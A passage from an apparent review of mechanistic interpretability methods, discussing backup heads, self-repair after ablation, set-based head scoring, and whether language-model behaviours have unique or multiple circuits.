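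Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers inherit this problem when they ask whether a behaviour would have occurred without some part. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, and either alone can drive it nearly to its maximum. Ablating one then barely changes the third neuron's activation, so a search that ablates one neuron at a time misses both. The two neurons may also have different roles. For example, one might respond to geographical terms and the other to political ones, and both may help the model name a country. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, though more varied prompts could reveal the difference.

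In cases of preemption, ablation can miss both the first cause and the backup. If the backup is perfect, ablating the first cause doesn't change the output, just as the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw. Mueller expects ablation to find the first cause and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect.

Mueller also argues that causal dependence need not pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Dependence does carry through if all influence has to pass through the middle link and the first link can put the middle one into any of its possible states. Mueller thinks this is rare for neurons and attention heads, since many other components influence the middle one and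 many paths go around it.

Researchers who trace a circuit link by link can't assume that its early parts affect the output. But if they keep only the parts that do, they may lose the explanation of how an intermediate result arises. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a very small language model, found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The published circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. He found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. He also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than counting.

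Mueller argues that testing parts one at a time can miss a redundant part even if it still shows a small effect, because researchers usually set a threshold and drop whatever falls below it. He doesn't accept missing a few parts to keep the search manageable, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions. These are good arguments that single-part tests can fail, but they don't establish how often the tests fail. Researchers had found preemption by then, but Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect in a network will often add up.

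### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-documented case was the Mary and John circuit of 2022. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name mover heads only because they ablated the three name movers together and then re-examined the remaining heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured the interaction in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, ablating the name movers again did little damage (0.28 of 2.57 logits), but ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

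McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in a larger model and a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute.

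The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. It should be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues describe in detail, one later attention layer raised its contribution sharply while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They also found that some late MLP blocks normally lower the preferred answer's score, and lower it less when the layer promoting that answer is ablated.

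The responses to ablation were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the response increased almost linearly with the ablated layer's direct effect, and a straight line explained 92% of the variance. But on average the responses restored only part of the loss at every layer after the thirteenth, so ablation still lowered the logit.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain them in general. They conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness.

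### Measuring the repair head by head

A whole layer is a lot to remove, and facts about baseball players are a small sample of what a model does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

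where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any simple rule or single mechanism would explain it.

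Part of the repair had nothing to do with other heads. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

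Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part behaves differently. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this rescaling made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

They also traced some of the repair to a few neurons in the last MLP block that had been partly cancelling the ablated head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference of 0.7 is counted as repair. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on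 more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already found attention heads that work this way. In GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 detects that the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text and lowers that word's score. It is one of the two negative name movers in the Mary and John circuit. When the name movers are removed, the negative name movers have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair in that task. The backup heads respond through a different mechanism.

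The proportions vary with the model and the amount of damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured them in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, by ablating heads that retrieve information from the prompt. It reports 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten of these heads, of which 0.51 came from parts other than the ablated heads and the known suppressors. The paper also found repair when the experimenters kept the heads and only stored their weights less precisely, so repair can occur without deleting parts.

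Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that this will distort a search for causes, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and a head that has lost two thirds of its apparent effect may still stand out. They worry more about borderline heads and about narrow tasks in which the repair is complete, which is close to what happens in the Mary and John task.

### A head's score depends on the company it keeps

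Mueller suggests using both noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested how far this helps in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the Mary and John task. They proved that the necessity effect from noising equals the sufficiency effect from denoising plus an interaction between the part and the rest of the model. Head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers, had a sufficiency effect of 2.575 but a necessity effect of only 0.294. It ranked first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

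Of the eight backups, four behave much like name movers. Denoising ranked them between 4th and 12th, while noising ranked them anywhere from 15th to 128th. But noising placed all nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising placed only one there, because the signal from these heads is useless unless later heads can act on it. Using both methods would catch more heads than either alone, but it still wouldn't show which heads work together.

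The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely the rankings from noising and denoising agree. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, their correlation was 0.919. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium 0.15. When the two prompts put the model into similar states, the later layers respond almost linearly to the small difference, so effects add and interactions shrink. However, with swapped names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 in the noising ranking.

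Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also patched heads in pairs and groups to find out which ones interact. In 36 of the pairs, one head was an S-inhibition head and the other was one of the nine heads that feed it. For all 36, patching both heads together caused a smaller loss than the sum of the losses from patching each one separately, as in the AND row of the table.

Patching the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, which suggests that these heads help. When the circuit was already patched, patching them raised the logit difference by 1.08, which suggests that they do harm. Both measurements are correct, so a single score cannot describe this group's effect.

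Gong and colleagues look for backups by comparing the effect of ablating each head $u$ in the intact model with the effect of ablating it when a known set of heads is already missing. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that this growth includes all the interactions, of every size, between $u$ and the missing set. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any test on single parts of the intact model.

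On the Mary and John circuit, the method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the result depended on removing the name movers in particular. But researchers have to know about the name movers before they can use the method to search for backups.

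### Scoring heads in sets

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, published a method that doesn't need this head start. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of heads, $M$, and overwrite all of them in the clean run with their values from the corrupted run. If a head and its backup are both in the set, their joint loss becomes visible.
2. Choose some heads downstream of the set and hold them at their clean values, so that they can't compensate. The method calls these heads witnesses, $W$. In the story of the rocks, this amounts to fixing that Billy's rock never hits. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, and her throw counts as a cause again.
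3. Let all other heads recompute, and measure the loss:

$$N(M;W) = m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{clean};\, M \leftarrow \text{corrupted},\, W \leftarrow \text{clean})$$

4. Average this over many choices of $M$ and $W$. To score one head, compare the sets that contain it with sets of the same size that don't.

When scored without witnesses or wider sets, the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit scored higher than the primary name movers, at 0.74 against 0.14. Under the new score the order reversed, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries.

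Random sampling is too slow for a large model, so the researchers built a program, JuntaLearner, that learns which sets are worth testing. Each head has a number that governs how often the program draws it. After each batch of tests, the program adjusts these numbers to favour sets whose removal harms the model's performance more. The sets start large and shrink, going from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets reveal drops in performance that occur only when several heads are removed together, and small ones help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in the same set. The program then ranks the heads by how strongly and consistently it favoured them throughout its training.

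Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared the resulting rankings on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the top-ranked heads are patched, and "net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks. All the scores give extra weight to small circuits and have a maximum of 1.

| How the heads were ranked | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
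|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| A fast approximation to one-at-a-time patching (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, the new method barely beats exact one-at-a-time patching. The top row has a clearer lead, but it uses the best of dozens of settings for each task, chosen by the same scores that the table reports, so some of that lead comes from selection. The results are better on Llama, the largest of the three models, where the fixed setting beat all the older methods on each measure when the five tasks were pooled. It was also faster on Llama, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 for exact patching, but it was two to eight times slower on the two smaller models.

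The benefit seems to come from testing heads in sets. Training on shrinking sets beat training on single heads on every measure in all three models. Holding witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved the net score but lowered the other two. None of the three default settings uses witnesses, and Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues have no settled account of when witnesses help. The main experiments cover only attention heads, so they would miss a backup in an MLP block.

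One-at-a-time testing therefore ranked the name movers and backups in the wrong order in the best-studied circuit, yet on average it did nearly as well as a method designed to correct it. The likely reason, given by Rushing and Nanda, is that most repair is incomplete, so the tests still detect most important heads.

### Several causes or only spares?

Self-repair after an ablation shows that the model can produce the behaviour in another way, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour had several causes all along. Similarly, if Billy's rock arrives after the bottle has broken, his throw isn't one of the causes, even though it would have broken the bottle otherwise. Measurements on the intact model are needed to tell whether it was already producing the behaviour in the other way.

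For some backup heads, such measurements point to a second cause. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four backups that resemble name movers had almost exactly the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. These heads contribute all the time, so "backup" is a misleading name for them. The 0.74 that the backups scored in *Slaying the Hydra* also came from patching them while the name movers were in place, when a pure spare would have scored 0. This makes the reversal to 0.60 against 1.16 slightly less impressive as a correction, because it restores the order implied by the labels "primary" and "backup", which are partly wrong.

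Other heads do behave like spares. Head 2 of layer 10 had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Head 2 of layer 11 counted against the right answer before the removal (−0.36) and in favour of it afterwards (+0.24).

Rushing and Nanda suggest how a spare could arise without a mechanism specifically for emergencies. They observed backup heads moving names on ordinary text, so those heads do this as part of their normal work. Perhaps an early layer signals that a name has to be moved, and once the first capable head moves it, the others no longer need to. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names too. This would be preemption in the strict sense, with the name movers in Suzy's role. The idea remains speculative and doesn't cover every case, since induction heads, for instance,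 don't seem to get repaired.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that researchers see spares because deletion is such a blunt test. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers changed their signal by degrees. At a dose $\lambda$ of +1 the core has its normal value, at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later part $r$ to the right verdict. A spare that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the signal gets weak and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

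$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Suppose a part has $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. In the intact model it contributes −1, which works against the right verdict. When the core is deleted ($\lambda = 0$), it contributes +0.5. Someone who compared only the model before and after deletion would see a gain of 1.5 and might conclude that the part had started compensating for the deletion, even though the way it responds to the core had not changed.

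Of 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, typically to within 9% of a part's range. On the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a standing response that ablation only reveals.

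That is strong evidence against emergency switches in this task, but it doesn't show whether a part was a cause or a spare. A part can have a negative slope whether it opposes the answer in the intact model, does nothing or already helps. Head 2 of layer 10, for example, goes from 0.05 to 0.31, so it would have a negative slope without ever opposing the answer. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes mainly from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and from parts the researchers picked because their weights point towards words for truth or falsehood.

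"Self-repair" therefore covers several situations that need different explanations. Rescaling by LayerNorm is neither a cause nor a spare. A suppressor that weakens when another part is removed was already active in the intact model, but it reduced the behaviour. A backup that contributes whether or not the name movers are present is a second cause, while one that contributes only when they are removed is a spare.

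McGrath and colleagues ask which part is responsible for the output, the one that acts in the intact network or those that compensate after an ablation. The answer depends on what one wants to explain. A backup head that was idle on a particular run doesn't explain why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" on that run, but it is among the heads someone would have to remove to stop the model from answering "Mary".

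## Does each behaviour have a single circuit?

Several quite different circuits might pass the usual tests for the same task, since a circuit passes if it reproduces the model's answers with few parts. Researchers still usually speak of "the" circuit for a task, as if any careful search would find the same parts of the model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, treat the possibility of multiple circuits as a problem of non-identifiability, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for each parameter. By analogy, a network's explanation is identifiable if no other explanation passes the tests researchers have set.

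### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2 small, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a complete search. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

An explanation had to specify where the computation happens (a subnetwork) and what it is (an algorithm, with a logical role for each neuron). More than one algorithm can compute XOR. A network could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if only the first check succeeds. Or it could check for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately, and output 1 if either check succeeds. Méloux and colleagues called two explanations incompatible if they gave different algorithms for the same behaviour, or placed the same algorithm in different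 neurons.

They searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every subnetwork on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that never made an error. For each one, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that matched the measured activations. This gave about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each intermediate result. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input, as in activation patching, and checked that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 placements passed without an error, and each algorithm had some.

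These counts overstate how varied the explanations are, since two subnetworks that differ by one connection count separately. But both algorithms achieved perfect scores in the same network, so the explanations do disagree about how it computes its answer. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

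The problem may be worse in toy networks, because they have a lot of spare capacity for one easy function. Networks that had to learn several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, and a language model has to fit far more than four skills into its parameters. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

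They also acknowledge that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists get the same predictions from the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, although the two describe different underlying quantities.

### Two subnetworks of GPT-2 that barely overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small, mainly on the Mary and John task. They started from DiscoGP, a search method that *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduced. Their version treats the model as about 32,500 connections between components and gives each connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A function $\sigma$ turns $l_e$ into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping that connection. Dropped connections carry zero, so the subnetwork has to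 do the task on its own.

The search minimises a sum of four penalties, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ on the last three:

$$P = P_{\text{fidelity}} + a\,P_{\text{sparsity}} + b\,P_{\text{completeness}} + c\,P_{\text{overlap}}$$

The fidelity penalty is high if the subnetwork gives wrong answers, and the sparsity penalty is high if it keeps many connections. The completeness penalty enforces a requirement that *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) spells out: the rest of the model should perform poorly without the subnetwork. Chen and colleagues added the overlap penalty. If $R$ is the set of connections in a subnetwork from an earlier run, and $|E|$ is the number of connections in the model, then

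$$P_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

so every connection that the new subnetwork reuses adds to the total.

With this penalty, they found two subnetworks, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name in every test sentence, but the two share only 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections (4.1%). Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, most of them about grammar, pairs of subnetworks scored at least 91% and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

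The circuits disagreed even without the overlap penalty, though the penalty widened the disagreement. Two runs without it, which differed only in their random starting points, shared 18.5% of their connections. Disagreement also depends on how much the circuit has to reproduce, so an undemanding test accounts for some of it. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two targets. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when a circuit only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

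A and B differ mostly in how their components are connected. Each uses about 70% of the model's components, and they share 64% of the components that appear in either one, compared with about 54% for random sets of those sizes. A list of components would therefore leave out most of the difference between them, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that such lists hardly distinguish one task from another.

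### Does the intact model run both?

Chen and colleagues contrast their alternative circuits with backup heads, which take over after an ablation. They say the alternative circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". But their own measurements are hard to reconcile with two independent circuits working at the same time.

Deleting A left 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, or 93%. If B was already producing the right answer by itself, the model should still have chosen the right name nearly every time. It did so for only 46.2% of the sentences, slightly worse than chance. Deleting B left 92% of A in place, and the model chose the right name for 45.8% of the sentences.

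One possible reason is that A and B both depend on some of the 96 connections they share, which would make them two versions of one circuit. Another is that B works only under the conditions in which the search built it, with everything else set to zero. After A is deleted, about 30,000 connections outside B are still active and could overwhelm its effect. The completeness penalty also favoured an A whose removal does this kind of damage, so the 46% figure partly reflects how A was chosen. Deleting only the 1,062 connections that belong to A alone would be more informative, because it would leave B intact.

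There is good evidence that the circuits depend on a few shared connections. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty, and the resulting subnetworks had 11 connections in common, which score over 90% on their own. Three of the 11 score 86.7% by themselves and form a path from the input through the first MLP block and head 7 of layer 10 to the output. When the researchers barred the search from using these three, it found no subnetwork that scored above 80% on the full task.

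This path probably doesn't solve the task the way the intact model does. McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 of layer 10 suppresses repeated words, and in the intact model it works against the right answer. In the three-connection subnetwork, no information reaches the parts of the head that determine where it attends, so it gives every position equal weight. If it still lowers the score of each word it attends to, it will lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. That would be enough to favour "Mary". On this reading, the search has turned a head that normally does something else into a way of counting names.

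Chen and colleagues emphasise a different result, that no connection in the path is indispensable. They removed the three connections from the otherwise intact model in every combination:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

This is a large interaction of the kind that one-at-a-time tests miss, but it doesn't measure how much the path itself contributes. Removing the final connection breaks the path, and accuracy is still 99.8%. Removing one more connection then lowers accuracy by another 68 points, so this drop must come from damage to other routes that use the same connections.

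Splitting the task by word order also produced good subnetworks that used none of the three connections. If the sentences all begin "Mary and John" and continue with "John gave", the right answer is always the first name. If they all begin "John and Mary", it is always the second. A subnetwork for one word order can choose the name by its position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so it may be solving an easier task.

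### Why many subsets can pass

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting rival circuits:

1. Near the model's normal state, each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to each logit. The effect of a subset of connections is then roughly the sum of their separate effects.
2. A large model has an enormous number of such subsets. If one rounds the logits to steps of size $\delta$, there may be fewer distinguishable results than subsets. Two subsets must then give the same result to within $\delta$, just as two of 13 people must share a birth month. If there are enough subsets per result, some matching pair will also have little overlap.
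3. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, differences this small cannot change the model's choice.

The second step shows that two subsets match each other, but both could be wrong in the same way. The proof assumes that they also match the full model. Each additional prompt also multiplies the number of possible results. For a model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 144 heads, the proof counts 156 removable connections, which form about $10^{47}$ subsets. The logits of two names on 78 prompts are 156 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be as many possible results as subsets, and the argument would no longer guarantee a match. Dividing the model into more connections only raises the number of prompts at which this happens. The argument makes rival circuits plausible but doesn't prove that they exist for a given task.

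The idea that effects add up has more direct support. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question he selected 12 MLP neurons and overwrote their activations with values from the first step alone, which asks for the country. This often changed the model's preferred answer from "Paris" to "France". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he tested them all.

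Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, overwriting all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, overwriting either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

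Simple addition could explain why two separate subsets of neurons can each change an answer. Suppose that six neurons can each shift the balance by 1 logit. If the right answer leads by 2.5 logits, any three of them will overturn it, which gives 20 different triples and 10 pairs of triples with no neuron in common. If it leads by 4.5, it takes five neurons, and any two sets of five must overlap. The neurons that Yavuz tested behaved roughly like this. Adding up their separate effects, with one scaling factor, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

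### Different circuits, same computation

Comparing two circuits connection by connection doesn't show whether they compute different things. A transfer test addresses this by running a circuit on a different kind of input from the kind it was found on. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to a copying task. The model reads a series of unrelated words, A B C D, then some filler and A B C again, and has to continue with D. Makou and colleagues drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

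In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger, which suggests some specialisation. But repeating the search with new examples from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band. Circuits from the same band overlapped only one to three percentage points more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38% of their combined connections if they came from the same band and 37% if they came from different bands.

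The circuits also worked on words from other bands. Their accuracy there was only two or three percentage points lower than on their own band. Makou and colleagues then started from a core of connections that the search had selected in all five conditions, and added further connections that it had selected for one band. They defined

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other bands}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the circuit's own band}}$$

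An efficiency near 100% means the added connections help equally with all kinds of word, and an efficiency near 0% means they help only with their own kind. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own band and by 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%.

However, in the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for common words are smaller and lack some connections found in the circuits for rarer words. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently bigger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

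A strict intersection of circuits, which keeps only the connections they all share, can mislead. Connections present in all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Connections present in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. If either of two connections is enough, one search may keep the first and another the second, so the intersection omits both.

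A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules, and direct ablations confirmed in six of them that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup relied on MLP blocks. In these six, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule transferred almost perfectly to each other, but circuits for different rules did not transfer (average efficiency −0.056).

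The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when one uses attention heads and the other uses MLP blocks, but it might miss a subtler difference. The method also keeps or drops each connection for all positions in the text at once, so it can't detect circuits that use the same connection at different positions. A copying task is also a favourable case, because it probably has only one mechanism to find. Makou and colleagues conclude that searches are unstable and that several subnetworks can describe the same computation. They leave open whether a model also contains independent parallel pathways.

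### One circuit, two mechanisms

The opposite error is to find one circuit where there are two mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) caused this error deliberately. They mixed additions such as "10 + 50 =" with prompts about boxes, which list what each box holds (a key in one, a rose in another) and then ask for the contents of one of them. Their search method estimates the importance of each connection on each prompt, averages the estimates over all prompts and builds the circuit from the highest-ranked connections. Their version of faithfulness compares logit differences, $m$, after subtracting that of the model with every connection ablated, $m(\varnothing)$:

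$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit that does worse than the fully ablated model gets a negative score. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with circuits made up of 5% of the model's connections:

| Prompts in the search | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

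The circuits for additions and boxes fail on each other's task, so the model seems to handle the two differently. Yet the mixed circuit does as well as the addition circuit on additions, and better than the box circuit on boxes. It shares 15% of its connections with the addition circuit alone, 55% with the box circuit alone and 28% with both. Its faithfulness alone would give no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

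Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For instance, they varied whether the Mary and John sentences had two or three people, and whether the question was about an earlier or later box. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

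The results varied a lot by task. All nine pairs of copying variants transferred both ways, which fits what Makou and colleagues found for a similar task. Only 3 of the 21 pairs from the Mary and John task transferred both ways. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are much weaker evidence, because a circuit from an easy variant may lack connections that a harder one needs, as with Makou and colleagues' circuits for common words. A failed transfer can also involve only a small loss, since Rai and colleagues counted any loss that exceeded the noise in the test prompts. That threshold doesn't account for the variation between repeated searches that Makou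 and colleagues measured.

Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. The median overlap was 45% for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 55% for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 54% for pairs that transferred in both.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer.
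2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total, and record each connection as present or absent.
3. Compress these long lists to 20 numbers per prompt and group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Search for a circuit in each group separately, with any existing method.

When a dataset mixed whole tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Within tasks, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, grouping mostly separated the two variants. The groups' circuits covered different variants clearly in four of these cases and weakly in a fifth, while random groups showed such a division in two cases. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split. The researchers also helped the method within tasks by telling it how many groups to form. They treat the groups as hypotheses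 about where the mechanisms differ, to be confirmed by further tests.

### Three reasons for finding several circuits

Two circuits found for one behaviour may describe the same mechanism. If so, repeating the search on similar prompts should produce circuits that differ about as much as the original two, and each circuit should work wherever the other does. The copying circuits meet both conditions. A single-cause explanation can then be right about the computation, even though the particular connections in it depend partly on chance in the search.

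The model may also run several mechanisms at once on the same prompt. A transfer test can't show this, because each circuit would pass it. To check for overdetermination, the experimenter has to disable each circuit's unshared connections, separately and then together. Because of self-repair, the experimenter also needs to measure each circuit's contribution before removing anything. This seems to happen in Llama-2 7B. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of that model by Dutta and co-authors, in which several pathways contributed to the same answer at once, each with information from a different part of the text. An explanation that includes only one of these pathways is incomplete on every prompt.

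Finally, the model may use different mechanisms for different inputs, as it seems to for the first and the eighth box. A single-cause explanation can then be correct for one prompt and wrong for another, and an average over the whole dataset will hide the difference. The main warning sign is that circuits found on each kind of prompt fail on the other, provided that circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of prompt do transfer.

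## How much of a behaviour do the named parts account for?

Even when a circuit is the right one for a prompt, it may account for only part of the model's answer. Researchers often express that part as a percentage, but they calculate it in several ways, which can give widely different results for the same features or components.

### Answers that are sums

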